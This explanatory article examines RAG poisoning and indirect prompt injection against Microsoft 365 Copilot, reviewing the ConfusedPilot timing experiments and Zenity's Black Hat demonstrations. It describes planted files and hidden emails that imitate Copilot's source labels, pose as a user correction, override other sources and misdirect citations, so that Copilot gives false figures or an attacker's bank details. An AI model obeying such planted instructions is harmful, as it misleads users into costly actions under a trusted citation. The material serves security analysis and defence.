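# Poisoned emails and SharePoint files in Microsoft 365 Copilot's answers

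## How Microsoft 365 Copilot finds company data and how an attacker's text gets in

Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for organizations. It answers an employee's questions from the emails, chats and files that the employee has permission to read, usually with links to its sources. (Some sources from 2024 use an earlier name, Copilot for Microsoft 365.) In 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the company Symmetry Systems, and others at the security company Zenity, showed that people who can place text among those emails and files can change Copilot's answers. They got Copilot to give out false sales figures, a false company announcement and an attacker's bank details without breaking into Microsoft's servers or altering the language model.

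A language model's training data contains nothing about a particular company's last quarter, so Copilot relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a document collection for passages relevant to the user's question and gives both to the model. RAG poisoning means placing content where that search will find it, so that the system gives the answers the attacker wants. Older "data poisoning" attacks change the model itself by tampering with its training data. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *ConfusedPilot* that their attacks leave the model untouched and work while it is in service, which makes them easier to mount and harder to trace.

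### One question, from prompt to citation

The Texas researchers invented a clothing company to explain their attacks. Its sales director, Bob, asks Copilot about fleece jacket sales in a region named Whoville. The answer is in a report by Alice, the regional sales manager.

Before sending Bob's question to the model, Copilot searches for related material through Microsoft Graph (the service through which Microsoft 365 programs reach an organization's content) and adds what it finds to the prompt. Microsoft's current description of the architecture calls this step grounding. The model responds to the enlarged prompt, and Copilot returns the response to the program Bob is using. Microsoft's documentation of the index also includes a second pass through Graph after the model has responded, which Microsoft labels "post-processing" and does not explain. Bob can use the citations, the links to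 sources that appear beside the answer, to open Alice's report and check it.

Microsoft's current support page says Copilot can draw on emails, files, chats and meetings, along with the web and anything the user attaches. A button named Work IQ now controls whether Copilot may use the work data, and it is on by default for people with the paid add-on license.

To answer a question, Copilot searches an index, a searchable copy of the organization's content, so changes to a file take time to show up in answers (index lag). Microsoft builds one index for the whole tenant, which is an organization's separate space within Microsoft 365, from the text-based files in SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing company documents. A second, user-level index covers an individual user's emails, documents that mention the user, and documents the user comments on or shares. Microsoft's documentation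 is inconsistent about this second index, describing it as existing today in one sentence and as coming "in time" a few lines later. According to Microsoft's list of supported content, Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files are in both indexes, a user's own mailbox is only in the user-level index, and shared and archived mailboxes are in neither.

### Matching by meaning

Copilot's index supports lexical search, which matches words, and semantic search, which matches meaning. Semantic search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that serve as coordinates for pieces of text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. According to RoyChowdhury and colleagues, the system cuts documents into chunks and computes an embedding for each. It then computes an embedding for each incoming question and retrieves the chunks nearest to it. They studied Copilot from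 outside, so they qualify this description with "to the best of our knowledge". In its documentation, Microsoft confirms the main point, that Copilot uses vectors and similarity search, and adds that word matching runs alongside.

This simplified example uses three coordinates and invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Real embeddings have far more coordinates, which do not have neat labels.

| Text | Clothing | Sales | Premises | Similarity to question |
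| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question: how did fleece jackets sell in Whoville? | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| "Fleece revenue in North Whoville rose 65% last quarter." | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| "Wash fleece jackets cold and hang them to dry." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "The car park closes at eight on Fridays." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, q for the question and p for the passage:

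similarity = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃) / (|q| × |p|)

Every list in the table has length 1, so the denominator is 1. For the revenue sentence, the sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.96. A system that passes on the two best matches would send the model the revenue sentence and the washing instructions, and leave out the text about the car park.

Now suppose someone adds a passage with the false claim that fleece revenue in North Whoville *fell* 65%. It concerns the same jackets, region and quarter as the true sentence, so its coordinates would be very close to that sentence's and it would also score about 0.96. Similarity search measures what a text is about and doesn't check whether it is true.

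Microsoft's ranking also uses signals such as the user's connections to colleagues. These can help find relevant work, but they could also raise the ranking of a planted file whose author works closely with the victim.

### What the permission check settles

Copilot searches on behalf of the person who asks, within that person's permissions. Microsoft describes the results as "security trimmed" in its security documentation, meaning that if Bob may not open a file, Copilot may not use it to answer him. In its 2024 documentation, Microsoft already limited Copilot to content that the user had at least permission to view. It also urged organizations to get those permissions right, including the ones they give to outsiders through shared channels in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program.

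This check protects confidentiality. It covers who may see a document, but not who wrote it, whether the author should be writing about sales, or whether the figures are right. It does not stop a poisoning attack, because the attacker wants the victim to have access. Eve, the disloyal saleswoman in the Texas example, owns her false report and shares it with Bob herself. Bob then has valid permission to read it, and so does Copilot when it works for him.

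### Why a document can act as an instruction

Microsoft (2025), in a post on its defenses against such attacks, explains that the application joins external text, such as retrieved passages, to the user's prompt and gives the model both as one input. Developers train language models to follow instructions written in ordinary language. If a retrieved email contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, even though the user only wanted the email as reference material.

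This is indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the assistant, but puts the text in a document or message that the assistant retrieves to answer someone else's question. For the concept, Microsoft's post cites *Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues about such attacks on applications built around language models. Microsoft notes that a plain text file is enough, and that an attacker can hide the words from human readers, for instance as white text on a white background.

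Other software has had the same problem of treating data as commands, and engineers have largely fixed it there. The best-known case is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a web page. The fix is to send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. His example is a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an order to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give such orders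 less weight. He thinks these methods lower the risk but may never remove it. Microsoft similarly calls indirect prompt injection "an inherent risk" of modern language models.

Copilot can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program with wide permissions that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, and the title *ConfusedPilot* plays on his term. Eve cannot edit Alice's report or hide it from Bob directly, but Copilot chooses which documents appear in Bob's answer, and an instruction in Eve's file can make it leave the report out. The term fits a little loosely, because Eve mostly exploits Bob's trust in the answer rather than a right to open files. David C says engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them where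 a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### The ways in

**A shared file.** RoyChowdhury and colleagues assume the attacker is an employee who stores a document on the company drive and makes it accessible to colleagues and to Copilot. This employee needs no access to the victim's other documents. The researchers complain that vendors concentrate on threats from outside the company and say little about insider threats.

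Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* describes a demonstration in which an employee, Jane Smith, shares a Word file with her colleague Kris Smith. Copilot uses the file to answer Kris even though he has not seen the notification or accepted or opened anything. Zenity Labs attributes this to both people belonging to the same tenant, and warns readers to remember it before creating a guest account for an outsider. The warning is reasonable, but the attacker in the published demonstration is a colleague, not a guest.

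According to Microsoft's documentation of the index, when someone shares a file through a link open to the whole organization, its content enters a user's index only once that user selects the link. This is consistent with the account of the unopened file if Jane shared the file with Kris by name, as the demonstration suggests. The product may also have changed since the demonstration. An organization would have to test its own tenant to know how it behaves.

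**An attacker can email the user from outside the company.** The attacker needs only the user's address, not an account in the company's tenant. Copilot searches the user's mailbox, including incoming mail. Microsoft's 2025 post lists email from an attacker as one way injected text can arrive. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, had used this route a year earlier in his Black Hat talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, where an email supplied the false bank details.

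Teams lets people message users in other organizations (tenants). According to Bargury's slides, Copilot picked up these messages and did not distinguish external senders from internal ones. One slide shows a real Kris Smith beside a fake one. The slides are the researcher's own account of the product in 2024. Microsoft still lists chats as a source for Copilot, but the list does not show whether Copilot now treats external senders differently.

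An insider's poisoned file carries an employee's name. Zenity Labs concede that their attack was "not perfect" because Copilot showed its source and listed Jane as the author. An outsider risks less but has to get past any mail filtering the company has.

### Getting retrieved, and then prevailing

A poisoned document in the mailbox or on the drive must still meet two conditions to work, according to Zenity Labs. The system must retrieve it when the victim asks the question the attacker is targeting, and its contents must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

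To meet the first condition, the attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask. For many business questions this is not hard, since somebody will sooner or later ask about quarterly sales or a supplier's payment details. The model receives only a selection of passages, so a planted text about jackets also has to compete with everything else the company has written about jackets to rank among the best matches.

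Whether the second condition is met depends on what else the search finds. If no genuine document covers the question, nothing in the search results contradicts a confident falsehood. If one does, the model receives both and may report both. This happened in the Texas researchers' experiment when Eve's sales report contained only false figures. Copilot presented it alongside Alice's report, with links to each, and the researchers counted the attack as a failure because Bob would have become suspicious. The attack worked when they added an instruction to use only Eve's report.

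The kind of text the attacker plants therefore matters. *False content* is an untrue statement that gives the model no instruction, such as a wrong revenue figure. A *planted instruction* is a command to the model, such as to ignore other sources or omit the citation. Many attacks combine the two, using false content to supply the answer and an instruction to keep the model from using competing sources.

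False content is also harder to defend against than a planted instruction. A filter or an attentive reader might notice an instruction in a sales report because it is out of place, but false content can look exactly like an ordinary document. The retrieval system treats it the same way as an honest mistake or an old draft that nobody deleted, and Microsoft warns users that Copilot can give outdated answers when it works from an earlier version of a file.

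### Corrupted answers and stolen data

Much of the public discussion of prompt injection in Copilot has been about theft. *EchoLeak* (2025) examines the most prominent case, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. A remote attacker could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, without the victim clicking anything. The email got in the same way as the bank details, but it was used to send company data to the attacker rather than to present the attacker's claim to an employee as company data.

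Several of Microsoft's safeguards work much better against data theft than against false answers. Microsoft stresses in its security documentation that an injected instruction can reach only the data the user can reach, that a person has to initiate or approve actions such as sending an email, and that it has removed unnecessary channels through which data could leave. A false answer, such as a wrong sales figure, can do harm within all of these limits. It draws on a file the user is allowed to read, it sends nothing out, and the user takes the harmful action, such as closing a sales region or paying the wrong account.

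Microsoft might not class such an answer as a security flaw. The 2025 post explains that any text in a model's input may influence the output, often without any security impact, and that Microsoft calls it a vulnerability when there is a security impact. The post's examples of such impact are stolen data and unintended actions by the application. A wrong answer alone is neither, but Microsoft doesn't present the examples as a complete list. Its support page leaves checking the accuracy of answers to users, who should review the sources and confirm critical details before sharing an answer or acting on it.

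## Live demonstrations of a false announcement and replaced bank details

Microsoft's advice to review the sources helps only if the citation beside an answer leads to the text the answer came from. In August 2024 Zenity published two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one, an employee planted a false announcement, and Copilot cited that employee's file. In the other, an outsider planted bank details, but Copilot cited a genuine file that the outsider had never touched.

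### A false announcement from a colleague

Zenity Labs published the first demonstration, by its researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat, on August 3, 2024. In it, Jane Smith has fallen out with Kris Smith and wants to mislead him. She picks a question she expects him to ask, "who is the next CEO of Microsoft", and a false answer, "Tamir Sharbat", the researcher's own name. A customized chatbot writes a text meant to lead another language model to that answer. Jane puts the text in a Word file named "Microsoft Update" and shares the file, which Kris never opens.

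Kris asks Copilot the question before he has checked his email. Copilot states outright that Tamir Sharbat is the next CEO. The citation shows Jane's file and her name.

The attack took very little skill. Jane wrote no code, broke into no systems and didn't compose the text herself. The file seems to have held false content rather than a planted instruction, because Zenity Labs describes a passage that supplies an answer and doesn't report any commands to the model.

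The question also suited the attacker because, unlike in the Texas experiment, Copilot's search had no genuine document to compete with the false one. Microsoft had announced no successor to its CEO, Satya Nadella, and an ordinary company's files would contain nothing about who would replace him. Zenity Labs claims that an attacker can make Copilot give any answer to any question, and suggests more harmful uses, such as misstating the amount owed to a vendor. But the company would probably have the vendor's real invoice on file. The demonstration covers one question with no competing answer, so it doesn't support the general claim.

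Jane could choose the file name in the citation but could not remove her own name. Someone who only glanced at the source might take "Microsoft Update" for an official notice.

### What the model received about a source

A careful person would wonder why news about Microsoft's leadership came from a co-worker's Word file. Whether Copilot's model could have detected this mismatch depends on what it received along with the text, which Sharbat had spent part of July trying to find out.

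For Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System*, Sharbat had Copilot retrieve a file and then tried to make it print the part of its own prompt that contained the file. The first results were close to random and differed each time. After tens of runs, Copilot printed a title, a file type and a last-modified time, followed by the file's contents. Sharbat considered that the model might have made these details up, but the type and time matched the real file, and a second, differently worded request produced the same kind of structure.

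He then repeated the technique with messages. According to Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages*, an email excerpt came with the sender's name and address and the time of receipt. Teams messages looked much the same, with an additional sender field inside the excerpt.

The details that Sharbat lists for files do not include an author's name. According to the Black Hat slides, the program on the user's screen receives a separate set of details about each source, which it displays with the citation. The model never receives this set. If Zenity reconstructed this correctly, Kris could see that Jane had written the file, but the model could not take her name into account when it composed the answer.

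With email, Copilot had some information about the sender, since an address usually shows whether a message comes from inside the company. Bargury's claim that Copilot made no distinction between external and internal senders is therefore about how Copilot used that information. Even a correct address would not have shown who was authorized to speak for a supplier about its bank account.

The slides also reproduce what Zenity presents as Copilot's system prompt, the instructions Microsoft gives the model before any user's question. Under these instructions, the model had to rely on search results for anything about the user's company. This is a sensible precaution against invented answers, but it makes the model dependent on whatever the search returns.

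All of these details come from a language model's description of its own input, obtained by prompting it in the summer of 2024. Sharbat's checks are reasonable, but Microsoft has not confirmed the details and may have changed the format since.

The most useful discovery for an attacker was the set of labels that marked where each excerpt began and what kind of source it came from. The labels were ordinary text in the same prompt as the excerpts, so someone who knew them could imitate them in an email.

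### A supplier's bank details from an outsider

Bargury and Sharbat presented the second demonstration on August 8, 2024, at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The victim needs to pay a supplier named TechCorp Solutions and asks Copilot for its bank details. The attacker has already emailed the victim from outside the company. Copilot answers with the attacker's account number and cites a genuine file.

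The victim does not have to open the email. According to MITRE ATLAS, the American nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Copilot indexed every message an inbox received, read or unread. A victim who did open the email would have seen little to worry about, because an attacker can put the text in the hidden code of a harmless-looking email, as Bargury demonstrates in TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*.

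The planted text discussed the supplier's bank details in words similar to those a person would use to ask for them, so that the search would find it. It also gave the attacker's account as the answer. So far, the method resembles Jane's.

The imitation labels came next and made the passage about the bank account resemble an excerpt from a document Copilot had found, rather than a stranger's claim in a message. The text after them was written as the user's correction to the instructions Copilot had already received, with an instruction to rely only on this email.

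A genuine file could therefore come up in the same search without affecting the account number in the answer. Jane's file contained nothing to keep genuine files from affecting the answer.

The last part of the planted text dealt with the citation. Three days after the talk, Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explained how citations worked. Copilot kept a numbered list of the sources it had retrieved. To cite one, the model wrote a marker containing its number, and the program on the user's screen turned the marker into a link. The model generated these markers like the rest of its answer, so instructions could influence them too. In Zenity's tests, Copilot cited sources that it had retrieved but would otherwise have left out, and put the citations wherever the researchers asked.

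The researchers could get Copilot to show any source already in its list, but no others. An outsider therefore could not make it link to an invented contract. An attacker who wanted the credibility of a genuine file needed the search to retrieve that file as well.

That is not much of an obstacle in this scenario, because a question about a supplier's bank details will tend to bring up the company's real records on that supplier. Unlike the true sales report in the Texas experiment, the true record here helps the attacker, because the record's name appears beside the false account number.

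### Why the citation matters more for the bank details

Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes this demonstration as keeping the original file references "for trustworthiness". Bargury told Schwartz (*How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, 2024) that the citation pointed to valid information the victim had created. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection and has no part in Zenity's work, likewise noted that Copilot displayed the attacker's information alongside an incorrect reference in the video (Willison, 2024).

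An accurate citation would have done limited damage to Jane's attack, because it would have named a colleague, and colleagues often share files about company news. Kris might have asked her about it, and he could also have checked a news site. An accurate citation would do more damage to the outsider's attack, because it would show that the account number came from an email, perhaps from an address nobody at the company knew. The victim can't tell a false account number from a real one by looking at it, so the source is the main way to judge it.

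The Texas researchers got Copilot to leave citations out, but a victim can see when a citation is missing. A misdirected citation gives him less reason to look further, because it points to a file that he or someone he trusts wrote.

To catch the fraud, the victim has to open the cited file and compare its account number with the one in the answer. The two should differ, because Schwartz describes the email as replacing a correct account number and Bargury called the cited information valid. Confirming only that the source is a reputable file, which many people would regard as checking it, would lead the victim to accept the wrong number.

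A misdirected citation could also slow an investigation. *Phantom References* explains that citations carry over a source's sensitivity label, a tag that marks how confidential a document is, and that Microsoft's systems log these labels for auditing. Staff who worked backwards from the answer might start with a file and an author that had nothing to do with the attack. Zenity did not test this, and the targeted company would still have the attacker's email in its mail system.

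### How much one successful attack proves

Both attacks worked at least once on Microsoft's live product. This is a stronger result than success on a laboratory imitation of Copilot, because the attacks had to get past Microsoft's actual defenses. Bargury told Schwartz that his team had found ten security mechanisms in Copilot, covering its inputs, its outputs and many steps in between.

Zenity did not publish the number of attempts or a success rate for either attack. Without them, a recording of a success says little about reliability. Suppose an attack works only one time in ten and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 20 tries is then

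1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A researcher with an unreliable attack would therefore have a good chance of recording a success in an afternoon. A criminal who writes to 20 companies would also have a good chance of succeeding at least once, provided that someone at each company asks Copilot the right question. A low success rate would make the demonstration less impressive, but the attack could still do harm.

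The result seems to have taken work. According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers developed their instructions by trial and error on a separate instance of Copilot. Sharbat's attempts to read the prompt in July produced different output from nearly identical requests. A real attacker could rehearse in the same way, since anyone can buy Copilot, but the rehearsal would not reproduce the victim's mailbox. The demonstration's victim appears to be a staged account, because the planted text on the slides includes a remark that Kris, a name also used in the first scenario, isn't real.

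According to the slides, the attacker must guess what the user will ask Copilot, and a request to summarize one's email is an example of a guessable question. A payment question is less predictable. The attacker has to know that the company pays this supplier, pick an employee who handles the payments, and hope that the employee asks Copilot instead of opening the last invoice. People who send fraudulent invoices already find out the first two, so the main new uncertainty is whether the employee will ask Copilot. The company's payment checks may also stop the transfer.

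Bargury claimed more broadly that an attacker who meets this condition can control Copilot completely. He compared the attack to remote code execution, in which an intruder runs programs on someone else's computer, and called it remote "Copilot" execution. The bank-details attack supports a narrower claim, that an attacker can control one answer and its citation. Copilot does not send money in any version of that attack. Other demonstrations in the talk, in which Copilot searched the web or presented a link to a fake login page, are closer to remote code execution.

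Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject. Its product page, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, advertises real-time detection of prompt injection in Microsoft's assistant, and Bargury told Schwartz in 2024 that he knew of no ready-made tool for detecting such attacks. Zenity therefore gains from a striking success and has little reason to publish its failures. It did admit, partway through the slides, that the team had not yet managed to get in from outside or get data out. Zenity also published the attack text and released a testing tool, so others could check its claims.

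### An exercise in one register and an incident in another

MITRE ATLAS added the bank-details case in March 2025 under the title "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". The "insider" is Copilot, which has the employee's access to company data, while the attacker is an outsider.

The catalogue separates exercises by researchers from incidents involving real attackers, and it lists this case as an exercise. It divides the attack into 14 steps, starting with the discovery that Copilot indexes unopened email and ending with financial harm, which MITRE says would occur if the victim went through with the transfer. *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, Zenity Labs' announcement of the entry, omits this condition and describes the victim unknowingly sending the money and suffering a loss, although this is only how the scenario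 would end and did not happen to anyone.

The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, classified the Black Hat findings differently. Its entry, *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), treats them as an AI incident that had "directly led to realized harms", because the exploits were real and not merely potential. The exploits were real, but a researcher's working exploit is different from a loss to a victim. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, described the attacks as proofs of concept and not as evidence that hackers were using Copilot widely in these ways. MITRE's label fits the bank-details case better, and counts of AI incidents should exclude this case.

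Zenity worked with MITRE on the entry and announced eight new techniques and four subtechniques along with it. The techniques, in roughly the order an attacker would use them, are these:

| Technique in MITRE ATLAS | What the attacker does |
| --- | --- |
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Finds out which sources the system searches |
| Discover LLM System Information | Learns the system's internal labels and keywords |
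| Retrieval Content Crafting | Writes text that a user's question will bring up |
| LLM Prompt Crafting | Writes instructions that get past the model's defenses |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Hides the text from human readers |
| RAG Poisoning | Gets the content into the data that the system searches |
| False RAG Entry Injection | Makes part of a message look to the model like a separate document |
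| LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | Alters parts of the answer that users trust, such as links and citations |

Citation Manipulation is a subtechnique of the last one. It covers wrong citations, invented citations, and correct citations attached to the wrong data. This is broader than what Zenity's researchers achieved in Copilot, where they could misdirect a citation but not invent a source.

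The breakdown helps defenders because each step is a separate opportunity to stop the attack. For example, a filter that spots instructions might catch the text posing as a correction from the user, while a citation check would have to compare the account number in the answer with the one in the cited file. However, the entry adds no independent confirmation that the attack works. It cites Zenity's own video, a Twitter post by Bargury and a news article carrying Microsoft's response.

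### Microsoft's response

Microsoft did not dispute the findings in its 2024 statements. For *Microsoft's AI Can Be Turned Into an Automated Phishing Machine* (2024), Wired interviewed Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, and reported that the company appreciated Bargury identifying the vulnerability and had been working with him to "assess" the findings. In Lazzaro's retelling for Fortune, Microsoft was working with him to "address" the vulnerabilities, a word that implies a repair and that Wired did not use.

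Misner also compared the abuse of AI "post-compromise", meaning after an intruder has taken control of an account, with other post-compromise techniques. The comparison is fair for several of Bargury's demonstrations, which started from a hijacked account. It doesn't apply to the bank-details attack, in which the attacker controls no account and only sends an email.

Microsoft gave The Register, another news outlet, a more general written statement. The company said it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems, and pointed customers to its range of security products. MITRE ATLAS reproduces the statement, which does not mention false answers or citations and gives no date for a fix.

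Zenity and Microsoft seem to have been on friendly terms. Zenity Labs' *A Summary of Zenity Research Published at BlackHat 2024* (2024) thanks Microsoft's security teams for their continued collaboration, and Bargury told Schwartz that they were "working really hard". Microsoft's staff knew about the talk in advance and were in contact with the researchers, so they could easily have objected if the attack had not worked. Microsoft's silence on the substance is therefore some evidence that the demonstrations were genuine.

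It is unclear whether Microsoft later blocked this email. MITRE's entry mentions no fix. For another Zenity attack, on a customer service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, MITRE notes in the same catalogue that Microsoft quickly fixed the problem and that the researchers' prompts no longer work, though others might. Microsoft may not have made a specific fix for the email attack, or nobody may have reported one to MITRE.

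Zenity continued to claim successful attacks on Copilot. In August 2025, Bargury wrote in his newsletter *Pwn the Enterprise* that the situation had worsened since the talk because AI agents could now take actions themselves. Zenity's product page describes a simulation from this later research in which a single malicious Teams message or infected document could manipulate Copilot's responses. The page is advertising, and it gives no number of attempts for the simulation either.

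## How quickly planted files take effect and how long they last after deletion

A planted file cannot affect Copilot's answers until it is indexed, and it may keep affecting them after deletion. Zenity published no timings for either delay. RoyChowdhury and colleagues timed both for SharePoint files, but not for email. Their planted files changed Copilot's answers within twelve minutes, and the false figures disappeared within about 75 seconds of removal.

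### Asking the same question until the answer changes

The researchers put malicious files on a SharePoint drive, asked Copilot the same question repeatedly, and recorded when the answer changed. They had filled the drive with documents generated from HotpotQA, a public dataset for testing question answering, in 500 folders of 1,000 files each. They then added 100 to 500 genuine documents about the topic under attack. The number of malicious files was 1% or 10% of the number of genuine ones.

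The table gives the delay in seconds before each of three kinds of planted instruction took effect. The override told Copilot to use only the false report. Another told it not to cite its source, and the third made it refuse questions on the topic by presenting the content as confidential.

| Genuine files on the topic | Malicious files | Override | No citation | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
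| 100 | 1 | 74 | 213 | 284 |
| 100 | 10 | 84 | 262 | 374 |
| 200 | 2 | 123 | 355 | 426 |
| 200 | 20 | 203 | 387 | 489 |
| 300 | 3 | 202 | 478 | 562 |
| 300 | 30 | 267 | 537 | 614 |
| 400 | 4 | 291 | 584 | 602 |
| 400 | 40 | 305 | 617 | 683 |
| 500 | 5 | 336 | 623 | 672 |
| 500 | 50 | 406 | 687 | 712 |

The override took effect in 74 to 406 seconds, the no-citation instruction in 213 to 687, and the refusal in 284 to 712. When an override was already working, the no-citation instruction took only 38 to 107 seconds and the refusal 57 to 138. An insider like Eve could therefore save her report at the start of a meeting, and Copilot could be using it before the meeting ended.

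The researchers attribute the rising numbers to Copilot needing longer to index more files. This makes sense if they uploaded the genuine files shortly before the malicious ones, so that all of them were in the same queue. In an ordinary company, the genuine reports would have been indexed months earlier and shouldn't delay a new file. They also suggest that Copilot takes longer to *retrieve* from a larger set, but it runs a new search for every question, so slow retrieval would delay each answer rather than keep the old answer in place for minutes.

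Indexing time also can't easily explain the differences between the three attacks. With one malicious file among 100 genuine ones, the override took 74 seconds and the refusal 284, although the files differed by only a sentence or two. Copilot may have followed some instructions only some of the time, and the method would count every failed attempt as delay. For example, if the researchers had asked every 20 seconds and an instruction worked one time in ten, they would have waited about 200 seconds on average even with the file already in the index. They report neither the interval between questions nor a success rate, so readers can't separate indexing time from failed attempts.

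When the attacker, Eve, could read only half of the 500 genuine files, the delay for the override rose from 336 to 587 seconds with five malicious files, and from 406 to 615 seconds with 50. This is hard to explain, because Copilot searches with Bob's permissions when Bob asks a question, so Eve's access shouldn't matter. RoyChowdhury and colleagues offer no mechanism. Perhaps changing the permissions on 250 files created extra indexing work, in which case Eve's access had little to do with the longer delay.

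These delays are all single figures with no measure of spread. They are good evidence that a planted file took minutes to work in this tenant, but weak evidence about what made it faster or slower.

### The copy that outlives the file

After Eve deletes her report, Copilot can keep answering Bob from the indexed copy until the index is updated. According to RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Copilot checks its answers for compliance before showing them, but this check doesn't verify that the source still exists. Bob receives the false figures with a citation that leads to a "not found" page.

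The researchers also measured how long genuine information kept appearing in Copilot's output after they removed it, because the same lag could expose a confidential document that its owner had deleted. They tested deleting the whole file and deleting only the passage that contained the information, and they checked both Copilot's chat answers and new documents that they had Copilot write.

| Removal | Survival in chat answers | Survival in new documents |
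| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting the false report | 42.4 ± 2.06 s | none |
| Editing out the false text | 74.4 ± 2.87 s | 38.8 ± 3.87 s |
| Deleting the genuine report | 164.2 ± 3.25 s | none |
| Editing out the genuine text | 183.4 ± 4.84 s | 143.2 ± 6.4 s |

Copilot would not write a new document from a deleted file, even while it still used that file in chat. The researchers don't explain why. Copilot may check that a file exists before writing a document from it, but take the text from the index. That would also explain why text removed from a file that still existed kept appearing in new documents for a while.

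The longest survival was about three minutes, and false information lasted 74.4 seconds at most. This is a real gap in a product that people trust to reflect their current files, but it isn't lasting contamination. It is also a hard gap to exploit on purpose. If Bob asks his question at a random moment in an eight-hour working day, the chance that he asks during the 42.4 seconds after Eve deletes the file is

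42.4 / 28,800 ≈ 0.0015, or about one in 680

Eve would do better to delete the planted file only after Bob has asked Copilot his question. The false answer would stay in Bob's chat, but its link to the file would stop working, so deletion would mainly help her hide the source.

Deleting the planted report would hide Eve's attack imperfectly. In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' example, the dead link still carries the report's title, which gives an investigator something to search for, although they claim that Bob could not possibly identify the attacker from such a link. A dead link is also a more obvious warning than the misdirected citation in Zenity's bank-details attack, though Bob might still assume that a colleague had moved the file.

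### Where the explanation doesn't fit the measurements

RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the survival times to periodic indexing, in which a deleted file stays available until the next update. But if updates came at fixed intervals and the researchers deleted files at random moments, the survival times would vary widely, because some deletions would fall just before an update and others just after one. The standard deviation would be about 58% of the average, or roughly 24 seconds for the deleted false report, compared with the reported spread of 2.06 seconds.

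The delay was nearly constant. This suggests that each deletion started its own update, which took about the same time each time, or that the researchers always deleted files at the same point in the cycle. They don't state the number of runs or define the ± figures. All six averages and spreads are consistent with five runs timed to the whole second, with the ± as a standard deviation, but this is inferred from the arithmetic.

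Given the small spread, chance is also unlikely to explain why the genuine report lasted almost four times as long as the false one. The researchers give no reason for this difference. Indexing doesn't depend on whether a text is true, so something else must have differed between the tests, such as the age of the files or the number of related documents. The researchers also don't say whether they started a new conversation each time they asked the question. If they didn't, Copilot's earlier answers would have been part of the context and might have led it to repeat old information.

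A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't explain why deleting Eve's file would make Copilot give only her version, as it does in the example of the deleted report. The file contains false figures but no override instruction, and when the researchers planted that kind of file without deleting it, Copilot showed Bob both reports. The researchers mention elsewhere that they combined the deletion attack with the override, so the file they tested may have contained an instruction that the printed example omits.

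The answer that the paper gives for this example may not be an exact record. It combines the dollar amounts from Alice's report with the percentage falls from Eve's, and names Alice as the author while linking to Eve's file. The survival times are therefore evidence that false information stayed in the answers for a short time, but they don't establish that it appeared alone.

### What Microsoft documents about the index

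Microsoft gives times for some changes to the index and none for others:

| Change | SharePoint files | Email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New item | Daily, for sites that two or more people can open | Unclear, possibly near real time |
| Edit | Immediately | No separate figure |
| Deletion | No figure | No figure |
| Change of permission | No figure | No figure |

The uncertainty about new email comes from an ambiguous statement that documents created by users are indexed in near real time "in the user's mailbox". The quoted phrase could refer to the items in the mailbox or to where Microsoft stores the user's index. Fast indexing of incoming mail would be consistent with Zenity's attack, which used an unopened email, but Zenity didn't time the attack.

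Less is known about deleted email. An email that a user deletes normally goes to the Deleted Items folder, which is still part of the mailbox, and the index documentation doesn't mention that folder. The 42.4 seconds measured for a SharePoint file therefore may not apply to a deleted email, such as a fraudulent one about a supplier's bank account.

For edits, "immediately" meant between one and about three minutes in the Texas researchers' tenant. The documentation and the experiment differ more for new files, since Microsoft's daily schedule would have kept some planted files out of the index for hours. That schedule predates the experiment, as Microsoft (2023) gave customers the same times in a question-and-answer session in September 2023.

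Ordinary SharePoint search may account for the difference, since Copilot might have found Eve's file that way before the daily update. In the forum thread *SharePoint index and crawling timeframes*, Ramesh (2025) asked how long SharePoint takes to index six million migrated items. A member of Microsoft's external staff replied that SharePoint Online looks for changes continuously, with no fixed schedule, and that some items appear in search almost at once while a very large migration can take from 24 hours to several days. Microsoft hasn't confirmed this explanation, and its own guide to making content findable contradicts the forum reply by describing a "defined crawl schedule".

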